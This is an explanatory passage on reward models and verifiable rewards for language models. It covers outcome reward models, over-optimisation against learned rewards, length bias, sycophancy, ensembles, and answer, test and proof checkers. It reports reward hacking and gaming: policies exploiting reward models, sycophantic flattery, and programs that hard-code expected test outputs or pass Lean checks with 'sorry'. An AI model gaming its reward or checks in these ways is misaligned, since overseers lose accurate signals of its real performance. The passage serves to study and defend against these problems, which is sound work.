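Scoring every token seems to make an ORM rely less on memorised answers, which it cannot use on a prefix that hasn't stated an answer yet. The token-by-token version learned more slowly than an ORM that gave one score at the end, but it ended up more accurate and was still improving when the other had begun to overfit. Most of this advantage disappeared with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. With 20 per cent dropout, the single-score version performed about as well as the token-by-token one, so scoring every token is one way to prevent overfitting but isn't necessary for a good ORM.

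Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the two networks separately. A large generator with a small ORM did much better than a small generator with a large ORM, possibly because a large generator puts more correct solutions among the candidates. Since small ORMs worked well, the researchers concluded that ORMs may often rely on fairly coarse signs of a good solution and not check it thoroughly. Such signs can be enough to rank ordinary samples from a familiar generator, but it is unclear whether they would remain reliable under heavier selection.

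Accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter models rose as the number of candidates increased to 400 and then began to fall, even though a larger pool can only raise the chance of including a correct solution. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions to which the ORM gives high scores. If one sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that scores higher than any correct one, the chance of drawing at least one is about 10 per cent with 100 candidates, 33 per cent with 400 and 96 per cent with 3,200. Voting reduces the damage because a single misleading solution no longer decides the answer, and the best number of solutions to include in the vote rose to about 30 with 3,200 candidates.

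### Mistakes in the labels

A solution can reach the right final answer through wrong reasoning, and the outcome label then rewards the reasoning along with the answer. How often this happens depends on the question. A guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, but when the answer is a whole number, wrong reasoning seldom produces it by luck.

An ORM does not necessarily learn to give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If solution prefixes containing a particular mistake lead to the right answer one time in ten, the squared error is smallest when the ORM gives those prefixes a score of 0.1. Cobbe and colleagues print an example in which the ORM gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct final answer. The low score is an error according to the outcome label, but the researchers considered it appropriate. They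 chose the example by hand, so it shows only that such cases occur.

Averaging does not protect against a flawed method that usually works. A generator that always subtracts the smaller number from the larger will be right on every subtraction problem with a positive answer. If the training set contains only such problems, the ORM cannot learn from the labels to score this method lower than a sound one. Labels on individual steps could catch the fault, but a person or an automated checker has to check each step.

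The answer key can also be wrong. When other workers solved the GSM8K problems again, 1.7 per cent still produced disagreements after a round of corrections, and Cobbe and colleagues estimated from this that the same share of problems was seriously faulty. One of the three problems they print to illustrate the dataset has a wrong answer. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party. Three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22, so 14 of the 36 cans remain. The reference solution adds a stray 3, counts 25 and gives 11 as the answer. A correct solution therefore gets the label 0, while one with a mistake that leads to 11 gets the label 1.

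### Scores as words, and a critic for code

The two extra parameters are not essential. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to write the token "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and used the probability of "correct" as the score. They labeled every step according to whether the final answer was correct. This method applies the same idea but scores fewer positions, and the ORM remains an ordinary language model.

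Programs can be labeled in more detail than right or wrong, because they can fail in different ways. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a sampled program a reward of −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed when run, −0.3 if it failed a test and 1 if it passed every test. They trained a second network, the critic, to predict which of these four outcomes a program would produce.

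During reinforcement learning, the tests determined the reward and the critic weighted it at each token. Like Paulus and colleagues, Le and colleagues used the reward of the model's default output as a baseline and subtracted it from the sampled program's reward. At each token, they multiplied the difference by the probability that the critic gave to the actual outcome. If the sampled program passes and the default one fails a test, the difference is 1.3. A token then has a weight of 0.26 if the critic gives "passed" a probability of 0.2 there, and 1.17 if the probability is 0.9. Le and colleagues had trained the critic only on its prediction for the whole program, so nothing directly ensured that its predictions at single tokens were accurate.

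They compared several ways of dividing the reward on APPS, a collection of programming problems of which 5,000 serve as a test set. The percentages are the problems solved with one program each by a 770-million-parameter model:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.00% |
| Same weight for every token | 1.62% |
| Weight falling steadily from first token to last | 1.64% |
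| Weight from the critic | 2.20% |

The critic did clearly better than the simpler weightings, but those had made the model worse than it was at the start. The model trained with the critic solved about ten more problems than the starting model, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the critic made reinforcement learning worthwhile, though it suggests that dividing the reward evenly did harm in this setting.

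The system also used the critic after training, when the model was generating programs. It first ran the programs on the few example tests in the problem statement. For each program that passed, it used a version of the critic to pick the opening section most likely to lead to success, and the model wrote a new ending for it. If every program failed, the system used the critic to select the most promising one for a separate repair model. With 1,000 programs per problem, the share of problems with at least one fully correct program rose from 17.78 to 20.98 per cent. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a later work on program repair, points out that such methods have the disadvantage of requiring an additional model, which the developer has to train and then run whenever the system is in use. Le and colleagues considered the extra training and computation minor, since a critic built on the smallest GPT-2 predicted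 the outcome of sampled programs with more than 75 per cent accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common each outcome was, because most of the sampled programs fail.

### Writing a critique before the verdict

An ordinary ORM reads a solution once and returns a number, so it cannot redo a calculation. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward model write out a check before it gives a score. Despite their name, generative verifiers are reward models, because they are not given a reference answer.

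The simplest version prompts the model with "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Its results were similar to an ordinary ORM's or slightly better. The gains were larger when the model wrote a step-by-step critique of the solution before giving its verdict. Because a critique can contain errors, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 critiques of each solution and averaged the probabilities of "Yes".

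They trained this version on written critiques from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had also written the solutions. They showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote the critiques, then kept those with correct verdicts. Without the reference, this filtering works poorly, because a random guess is right half the time and a worthless critique often survives. The reward model never saw the reference, in training or afterwards, so it had to learn to find the errors without one.

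In one example, two streaming services normally cost $10 each, and a customer saves 20 per cent by taking both. The solution misses the word "each" and gives the price of the pair as $8 instead of $16. An ordinary ORM scored this solution 0.999. The critique identified the mistake, and the averaged score was 0.0015.

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on school arithmetic alone and then tested them on harder subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. For the three more advanced subjects, the solved percentages were:

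| Subject | One solution, no selection | Ordinary ORM | With written critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The ordinary ORM accounts for most of the improvement in each row, and the critiques add between 1.3 and 3.5 points. The critiques helped more on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the critique-writing model needed 6.4 times fewer solutions to match the ORM's result with 32 candidates. That comparison doesn't count the critiques. Choosing among 32 solutions with 32 critiques each requires generating 1,024 critiques per problem, whereas an ORM reads each solution once. But on college mathematics, one critique per solution was enough to beat the ORM.

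Zhang and colleagues mixed examples of correct solutions into the training data, so that the same model learned both to solve problems and to check solutions. This improved its checking on all tasks, much as the next-word loss had helped Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, but too many of these examples made its checking worse. Zhang and colleagues tested their models only for choosing among finished solutions and left reinforcement learning to future work.

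### Where outcome reward models are still used

Lambert calls ORMs a relatively niche subject in language model post-training, and says that open-source tools support them less well than preference reward models. The term is also used more loosely than it once was. Some researchers reserve it for networks that score each token, as Cobbe and colleagues did, while others use it for any model trained to predict whether a response is correct. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also includes models trained on preferences between complete answers. A claim that "ORMs" are common may therefore refer mostly to preference reward models.

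Liu and colleagues describe three uses for reward models in reasoning tasks: selecting among candidate answers when a system is in use, filtering model-written solutions before they become training data, and providing rewards during reinforcement learning. A reward model is most useful where a reference answer is missing, as it usually is when a system is in use, or where one is expensive to obtain or hard to compare with a response.

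During reinforcement learning on mathematics, developers often have the correct answers, so a learned outcome score has a smaller role. *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that scores intermediate steps, and uses an ORM as a baseline for it when choosing among up to 1,024 finished solutions. For reinforcement learning, it combines the step-scoring model with a program that checks the final answer, without an ORM.

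The ordinary ORM still suits some applications better because it needs less compute. In the comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected for their survey, reward models that write critiques usually did better than those that return only a number, at least for selecting answers, but they were slower. For systems that must score many responses, Liu and colleagues suggest lighter models, or a light model backed by a heavier one.

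Liu and colleagues also warn that a reward model that accurately tells right solutions from wrong ones may still give poor results when developers use its scores for selection or training. Reward models, especially those that return only a number, often become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format differs from their training data.

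## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on responses like the ones in its training data. Reinforcement learning then shifts the responses towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Training reinforces a response that the reward model overrates as strongly as one that merits the same score. True quality may eventually fall while the measured reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

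### Why an accurate reward model misleads

Part of the problem is plain selection. Suppose that a reward model's score equals the true quality of a response plus an independent error. The response with the highest score is then probably good, but it is also probably one that the model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of the score is real when quality and error both follow normal distributions. With both averages set to zero,

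expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If the two variances are equal, half of the score reflects true quality, on average. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the best-scoring of 100 responses would average about 3.5 in score and 1.8 in quality. For the best of 1,000, the figures would be 4.6 and 2.3. The score exaggerates the improvement, but with errors of this kind, choosing from more responses still raises average quality. Rare, very large errors can lower it, and they are a likely reason why accuracy fell beyond 400 candidates in the experiments of Cobbe and colleagues.

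A second problem is that training moves the policy towards text unlike the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns to favour length, with no examples to show where longer answers stop being better. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra words no longer improve them. They expect that this shift in the policy's outputs is the main reason true quality eventually falls.

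The reward model can also learn to favour a feature that is common in good responses but doesn't make them good. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the added question about 66 per cent of the time. People often ask for advice on other forums, so the question presumably appeared in many good summaries in the training data. The 6.7-billion-parameter model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time.

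Length can mislead a reward model in both of these ways, but the remedies differ. More varied training data can give the model examples of very long answers. Breaking a false association between length and quality requires pairs in which the longer answer is no better, such as a padded answer and a short one with the same content.

### Human preference against optimisation strength

Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation with human judges. They trained several summarisation policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how far each policy moved from the starting model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation labellers liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores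 became anti-correlated with human preference.

The paper's main results come from policies with a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from the starting model, but it also prints samples from one that had reached about 250. Over a 48-token summary, a divergence of 250 makes each chosen token about 180 times as probable, on geometric average, as it was under the starting model. For a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, this policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a cheating flatmate's rent have much the same form, including the words "stubbornly" and "pls halp". The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, which may be why the reward model continued to score them highly.

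### The gold reward model

Human judgements are too expensive to trace such curves in detail. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and could check the gold score at every stage by running the gold model.

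They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, a formula gives the divergence directly:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Two curves fitted the gold score well, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning with PPO:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

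To find the peak for best-of-n, set the slope α − 2βd to zero. This gives d = α/2β, where the true reward is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen here for easy arithmetic. The peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 147 samples:

| n | KL divergence | d | True reward |
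|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Eight samples provide four-fifths of the possible gain. Increasing the number from 147 to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much computation and loses a third of the possible gain.

For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7 with a reward of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the reward to 1.79. Using a larger reward model has roughly this effect. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size, while β fell steadily as the models grew.

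More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no higher a gold score than one pass, whereas one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave a much higher one. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

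Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human labellers rated the two methods' summaries about equally at equal reward.

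These curves are averages over many prompts. On a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response the proxy ranked highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is therefore "true" only because the researchers chose to treat it as the true reward. Still, Stiennon's human labellers produced the same rise and fall, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with a different family of models.

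Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied this effect with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each achieved with best-of-n, up to n = 8,192. The peak grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold increase in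 M, √log M rises by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

In their explanation, Aouad and colleagues treat the true rewards as random draws from a normal distribution. The best of N draws lies at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, so developers can't use it to find a response much better than the best of 2M draws. The reward of a policy with a KL divergence of K is also limited, to √(2K) standard deviations above the mean. Whichever limit is lower applies. In this model, a developer should let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt, because increasing K faster adds risk without raising the achievable reward. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses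 that imitates KL-penalised training. They ran no reinforcement learning and used no human labels.

### Length, agreement and confidence

In experiments with a gold model, the labels are correct by definition, but people's choices can reward things the developer doesn't want, as they did with the copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments.

Length is the most thoroughly measured case. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) found that in three settings, most of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer responses. Training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over models trained only on demonstrations. The paper traced the bias mainly to reward models, which had learned it from preference data.

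The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues also had this bias. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63 to 66 per cent of the time (the paper's main text and appendix differ). When the improvement made the summary longer, the model and the people both preferred it about 89 per cent of the time. But length did not account for all of that system's success. After a statistical correction for length, labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time, only about 5 points less than without the correction. The task limited summaries to 48 tokens, which left little room for padding.

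Sycophancy is agreement with users at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it more narrowly as agreement with a false stance, so agreement with a correct user does not count. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) measured sycophancy in a 52-billion-parameter assistant during reinforcement learning against a preference reward model. The assistant increasingly praised work that the user liked and adjusted its answers to the user's beliefs, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated a user's factual mistake.

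More recent work suggests that the preference data plays a smaller role. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human choices, including Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Optimisation can magnify a small tendency, though, so a weak preference for agreement in the data could still produce a strongly sycophantic policy. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). The rollback doesn't identify the cause, because developers often change several things in one update.

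The evidence on confident style is thinner. In its review of earlier work, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic response over a correct one. Such a response is both persuasive and agreeable, so the choice doesn't show how much the style contributed.

### Penalties and early stopping

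The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is still reliable. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without one, then tried several strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which has the same effect as stopping training early. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, widening the gap between them. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

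A divergence from the starting model that is safe for one policy may be unsafe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method that encourages varied output but does not penalise this divergence. Policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without an immediate collapse, while a 2.8-billion-parameter policy over-optimised severely at a similar divergence. Gao's policies peaked at nearly the same divergence, but there were only two, both from the GPT-3 family.

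Early stopping works if the developer can tell when the true reward has peaked, but the training reward can't show this because it is still rising. Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons, which are slow and expensive to repeat during a run. A second reward model could be a cheaper check. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising against one reward model doesn't always improve the score from another trained on the same data. A fall in the second score would therefore be a reason to stop, but a rise would be weak evidence of real improvement if both models had learned the same mistake.

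### Several reward models at once

Another way to use several reward models is to combine their scores into a single reward. If three models score a strange response 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, the average is 0.4. A more cautious rule uses the lowest score, −0.5, and another subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the models from the average.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested both rules against a gold reward model. With best-of-n, neither rule led to over-optimisation, even when 25 per cent of the labels were wrong, whereas plain averaging did at that noise level. With PPO, both rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, and *Scalable Ensembling* found that one network with three separate output layers did about as well as three full models.

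The cautious rules help only when the models disagree. If all three have learned to favour long answers, a padded answer may get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.85, and the lowest score is still high. Eisenstein and colleagues found several kinds of reward hacking that persisted for this reason. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but even the separately pretrained members shared some errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists further variants, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models into one, so that only one model has to be run.

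### Retraining on fresh samples

Stiennon and colleagues retrained their reward model several times as they collected more labels. The first version learned from about 10,800 comparisons and the last from about 65,000. More than 8,000 of those 65,000 were between summaries by policies trained against the previous reward model. The team also improved the training settings and cleaned the data, so the effect of adding the policies' summaries cannot be isolated.

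Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Suppose that the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. In the example with α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would raise the true reward from 1.79 to about 4.3, a calculated result that the paper does not test. The formula also implies that gains grow without limit as rounds are added, so it must fail at some point, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

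Fresh labels correct a reward model's errors on new text, but not the labellers' own preferences. If people choose the more flattering of two responses, training on another 10,000 of their choices will make the reward model predict that preference more precisely.

### What carries over to outcome reward models

Almost all of this evidence comes from preference reward models, so applying it to ORMs is partly an inference. Selection and shifts in the policy's outputs should also affect ORMs, because they can affect any score learned from a limited sample. Researchers have also seen policies exploit process reward models and language models that judge answers.

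Sycophancy arises mainly from rewards learned from preference labels. If a user suggests a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and the model agrees, the solution scores 0 against the answer key, however pleasant the wording. An ORM could still learn to reward agreement if the users in its training data were nearly always right.

An answer key doesn't reward length or confident style, but both may be correlated with correctness. A generator may write short solutions to easy problems and long, hesitant ones to problems it gets wrong. An ORM trained on these samples could learn to favour brevity and confidence, and a policy trained against it might then leave out necessary steps and sound sure of the result. The length bias could thus be the opposite of the one in preference models.

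Over-optimisation of an ORM should be easier to detect. Its score estimates the probability that a solution is correct, so a developer can compare the average score with the share of answers that match a key. If the average score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while accuracy stays at 60 per cent, the policy is exploiting the ORM. Retraining is also easier, since a program can label the new samples. Both advantages require an answer key for the prompts, and a developer who has one can use it to reward the policy directly.

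## Programs that check the answer

Researchers rewarded models directly for right answers years before *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Programs also computed BLEU and ROUGE, but those scores measured how closely the model's wording resembled a reference.

### Running the query

In *Seq2SQL* (2017), Zhong, Xiong and Socher trained a network to translate ordinary questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Their dataset, WikiSQL, contained 80,654 questions with matching queries and covered 24,241 tables from Wikipedia.

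Ordinary next-word training can penalise a correct SQL query. A query for men over 18 returns the same rows whether it states the age condition or the sex condition first, but if the reference query puts age first, training penalises the other order. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran each generated query on the database and gave a reward of −2 if it was not valid SQL, −1 if it ran but returned the wrong result, and +1 if it returned the right one. They used this reward only for the part of the query that filters rows, and only after training that part on reference queries in the ordinary way.

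Reinforcement learning raised the share of queries with the right result from 57.1 to 59.4 per cent. The paper's headline improvement, from 35.9 to 59.4 per cent, came mostly from the design of the network. Limiting the output to column names, SQL keywords and words from the question brought the figure to 53.3 per cent, and generating the query in three separate parts brought it to 57.1. According to *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021), later work also found that reinforcement learning added little here, because a model does not need to write the conditions as a sequence.

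A query can also earn the reward without answering the question. In one example from the paper, the question is how many Canadian football teams are from York College, and the table lists drafted players. The reference query counts rows with "York" in the college column rather than distinct teams, and returns 2. That number is right only because the two York players went to different teams. A query that counted players would also return 2 and earn the reward.

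Zhong and colleagues had a reference query for every question, but their reward used only the query's result. *Learning to Generate Structured Queries from Natural Language with Indirect Supervision* (2018) trained a SQL generator by reinforcement learning from questions and answers, without reference queries. A model trained with a checker can thus learn to produce solutions that nobody has written out.

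### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

Few question-and-answer datasets include the reasoning that leads to the answers. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used expert iteration to build a training set of reasoning, scoring each response against the known answer. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for every training question. They kept the responses with the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and used the improved model to generate the next round of responses. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original pretrained model, to limit overfitting.

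Questions that the model always gets wrong add nothing to the training set, so progress eventually stops. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint and asked it for reasoning that leads to that answer. They then trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed.

The resulting model scored 72.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, or 68.8 per cent without the hints. The same model fine-tuned to state answers directly scored 60.0 per cent, and a version of GPT-3 about 30 times as large, trained the same way, scored 73.0 per cent. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the method raised accuracy from 5.8 to 10.7 per cent.

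On CommonsenseQA, a correct answer is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a random guess is right one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more varied responses instead of using the hints, and the models performed worse. More of the correct answers came from incorrect reasoning, and training on that reasoning kept the model from generalising. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often improves accuracy but makes calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, much worse.

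### Matching a final answer

A program that checks answers to mathematics problems has to extract the answer from the response before it can compare, say, "0.5" with the reference answer "1/2". Extraction is easiest if the prompt tells the model where to put the answer. Lambert describes the usual convention of putting it in \boxed{}, a mathematical typesetting command, so that a simple search pattern can find it. A phrase such as "The answer is" can serve the same purpose. Without a fixed format, extraction involves guesswork. When Lambert and colleagues evaluate models on GSM8K, they take the last number in the response. This works if the model stops after answering, but it would extract 16 instead of 6 from "Each person gets 6 cookies, so there is enough for all 16". For the harder MATH problems, they try three extraction methods, both in evaluation and in computing the reward.

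Normalisation removes some differences in notation. The program deletes spaces and dollar signs, and rewrites the various typesetting commands for a fraction in a single form, such as "1/2". Deleting commas turns "1,234" into 1234, as intended, but it also turns the pair "1,2" into 12. After normalisation, "0.5" and "1/2" are still different strings, so a checker that only compares normalised strings rejects a correct answer.

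To test for equivalence, the program parses the model's answer and the reference answer as mathematical expressions, subtracts one from the other and checks whether the difference is zero. This test accepts 0.5 where the reference has 1/2, and x² + 2x + 1 where it has (x + 1)². DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the algebra library SymPy for such comparisons when it selected solutions for training, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

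The developer still has to decide how lenient the test should be. If the reference is 1/3, an exact comparison rejects 0.333. A tolerance of 0.001 accepts it, but also accepts 0.3325, which may come from a mistake. If the question asks the model to simplify 2/4, an equivalence test accepts "2/4" because it equals 1/2.

### Running tests on a program

For code, the checker runs the model's program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. In Lambert's example, the model has to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the checker tests it at 0, 1 and 10, where the answers are 0, 1 and 55. Many developers give a reward of 1 only if every test passes, while others give partial credit based on the share of tests passed.

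Developers run the program in an isolated environment, often called a sandbox, because nobody has reviewed the code beforehand. A typical checker starts a fresh process or container without network access, copies in the program, sets limits on time and memory, supplies the inputs, records the outputs and then deletes the container. This protects the developer's machines from programs that delete files or never stop. The expected outputs should stay outside the sandbox, where the program can't read them.

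Passing the tests shows only that the program gave the right outputs for the inputs tried. A function that just stored the three expected answers, 0, 1 and 55, would pass Lambert's three tests. Lambert's own sample solution is correct for every input but slow, because each call makes two more. It needs about 40 billion calls to compute the 50th Fibonacci number, so whether it earns the reward depends on whether the tests include large inputs and a time limit. DeepSeek's competition problems have hidden tests for both correctness and speed.

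Good tests are often hard to obtain. Competition websites don't publish theirs, so DeepSeek had one of its language models write programs that generate test inputs for 7,655 problems from two such sites. Some of the inputs were very large, designed to slow down inefficient solutions. The developers used known correct submissions to find and discard invalid tests, then chose tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. This method depends on an archive of right and wrong human solutions, which most programming tasks don't have.

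### Checking a formal proof

A program can't reliably check a proof written in ordinary prose, but it can check one written in a formal language such as Lean. Lean translates the proof into elementary steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. People don't need to trust whatever produced the proof, and the kernel is small enough for them to inspect closely. Unlike a test suite, a checked proof can cover infinitely many cases, such as every whole number.

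The kernel establishes that the formal statement is true given the axioms, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Dividing by zero also gives 0. A person or model that translates a problem about differences into natural numbers may therefore change the problem. A translation can also accidentally include contradictory assumptions, such as x > 1 and x < 1. Any conclusion then follows, so the kernel can correctly accept a proof that doesn't solve the original problem.

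A checker built around the kernel must also confirm that the policy proved the assigned theorem. It has to reject any submission that changes the statement, adds a new axiom or uses Lean's placeholder "sorry", which lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning.

Proof checking was also in use before the term RLVR existed. Zelikman and colleagues note that earlier work applied expert iteration to problems that someone first had to translate into Lean. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's mathematics data because their correctness is difficult to determine, and used only problems whose answer is a number, expression or equation.

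### How DeepSeek moved from learned rewards to rules

DeepSeekMath (2024), which introduced GRPO, used a trained reward model to score the policy's solutions, even though the training questions came with answers. It tested scoring whole solutions and scoring individual steps, and one version retrained the reward model as the policy improved.

*DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025, and a revised version followed in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek kept GRPO but replaced the reward model with rules for all reasoning tasks. It explained that "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning" and that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates training. Both objections apply to models that score finished answers and to models that score steps.

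The paper documents reward hacking in a narrower case, in which DeepSeek trained against a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. This is good evidence against training for long on a preference reward model, but it doesn't show how an outcome reward model trained on mathematics would have done on mathematics.

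The rules covered four kinds of reasoning question, and general questions kept their reward models:

| Prompts | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 competition problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Match with the correct option or number |
| General | 66,000, plus 12,000 on safety | Reward models |

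### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage because it hypothesized that human examples might limit the ways of reasoning the model would try.

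The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. For mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags, separate from the answer, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

At each step, the policy generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it generated about 5.3 million responses, all of which needed scores. The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it could move from the original model.

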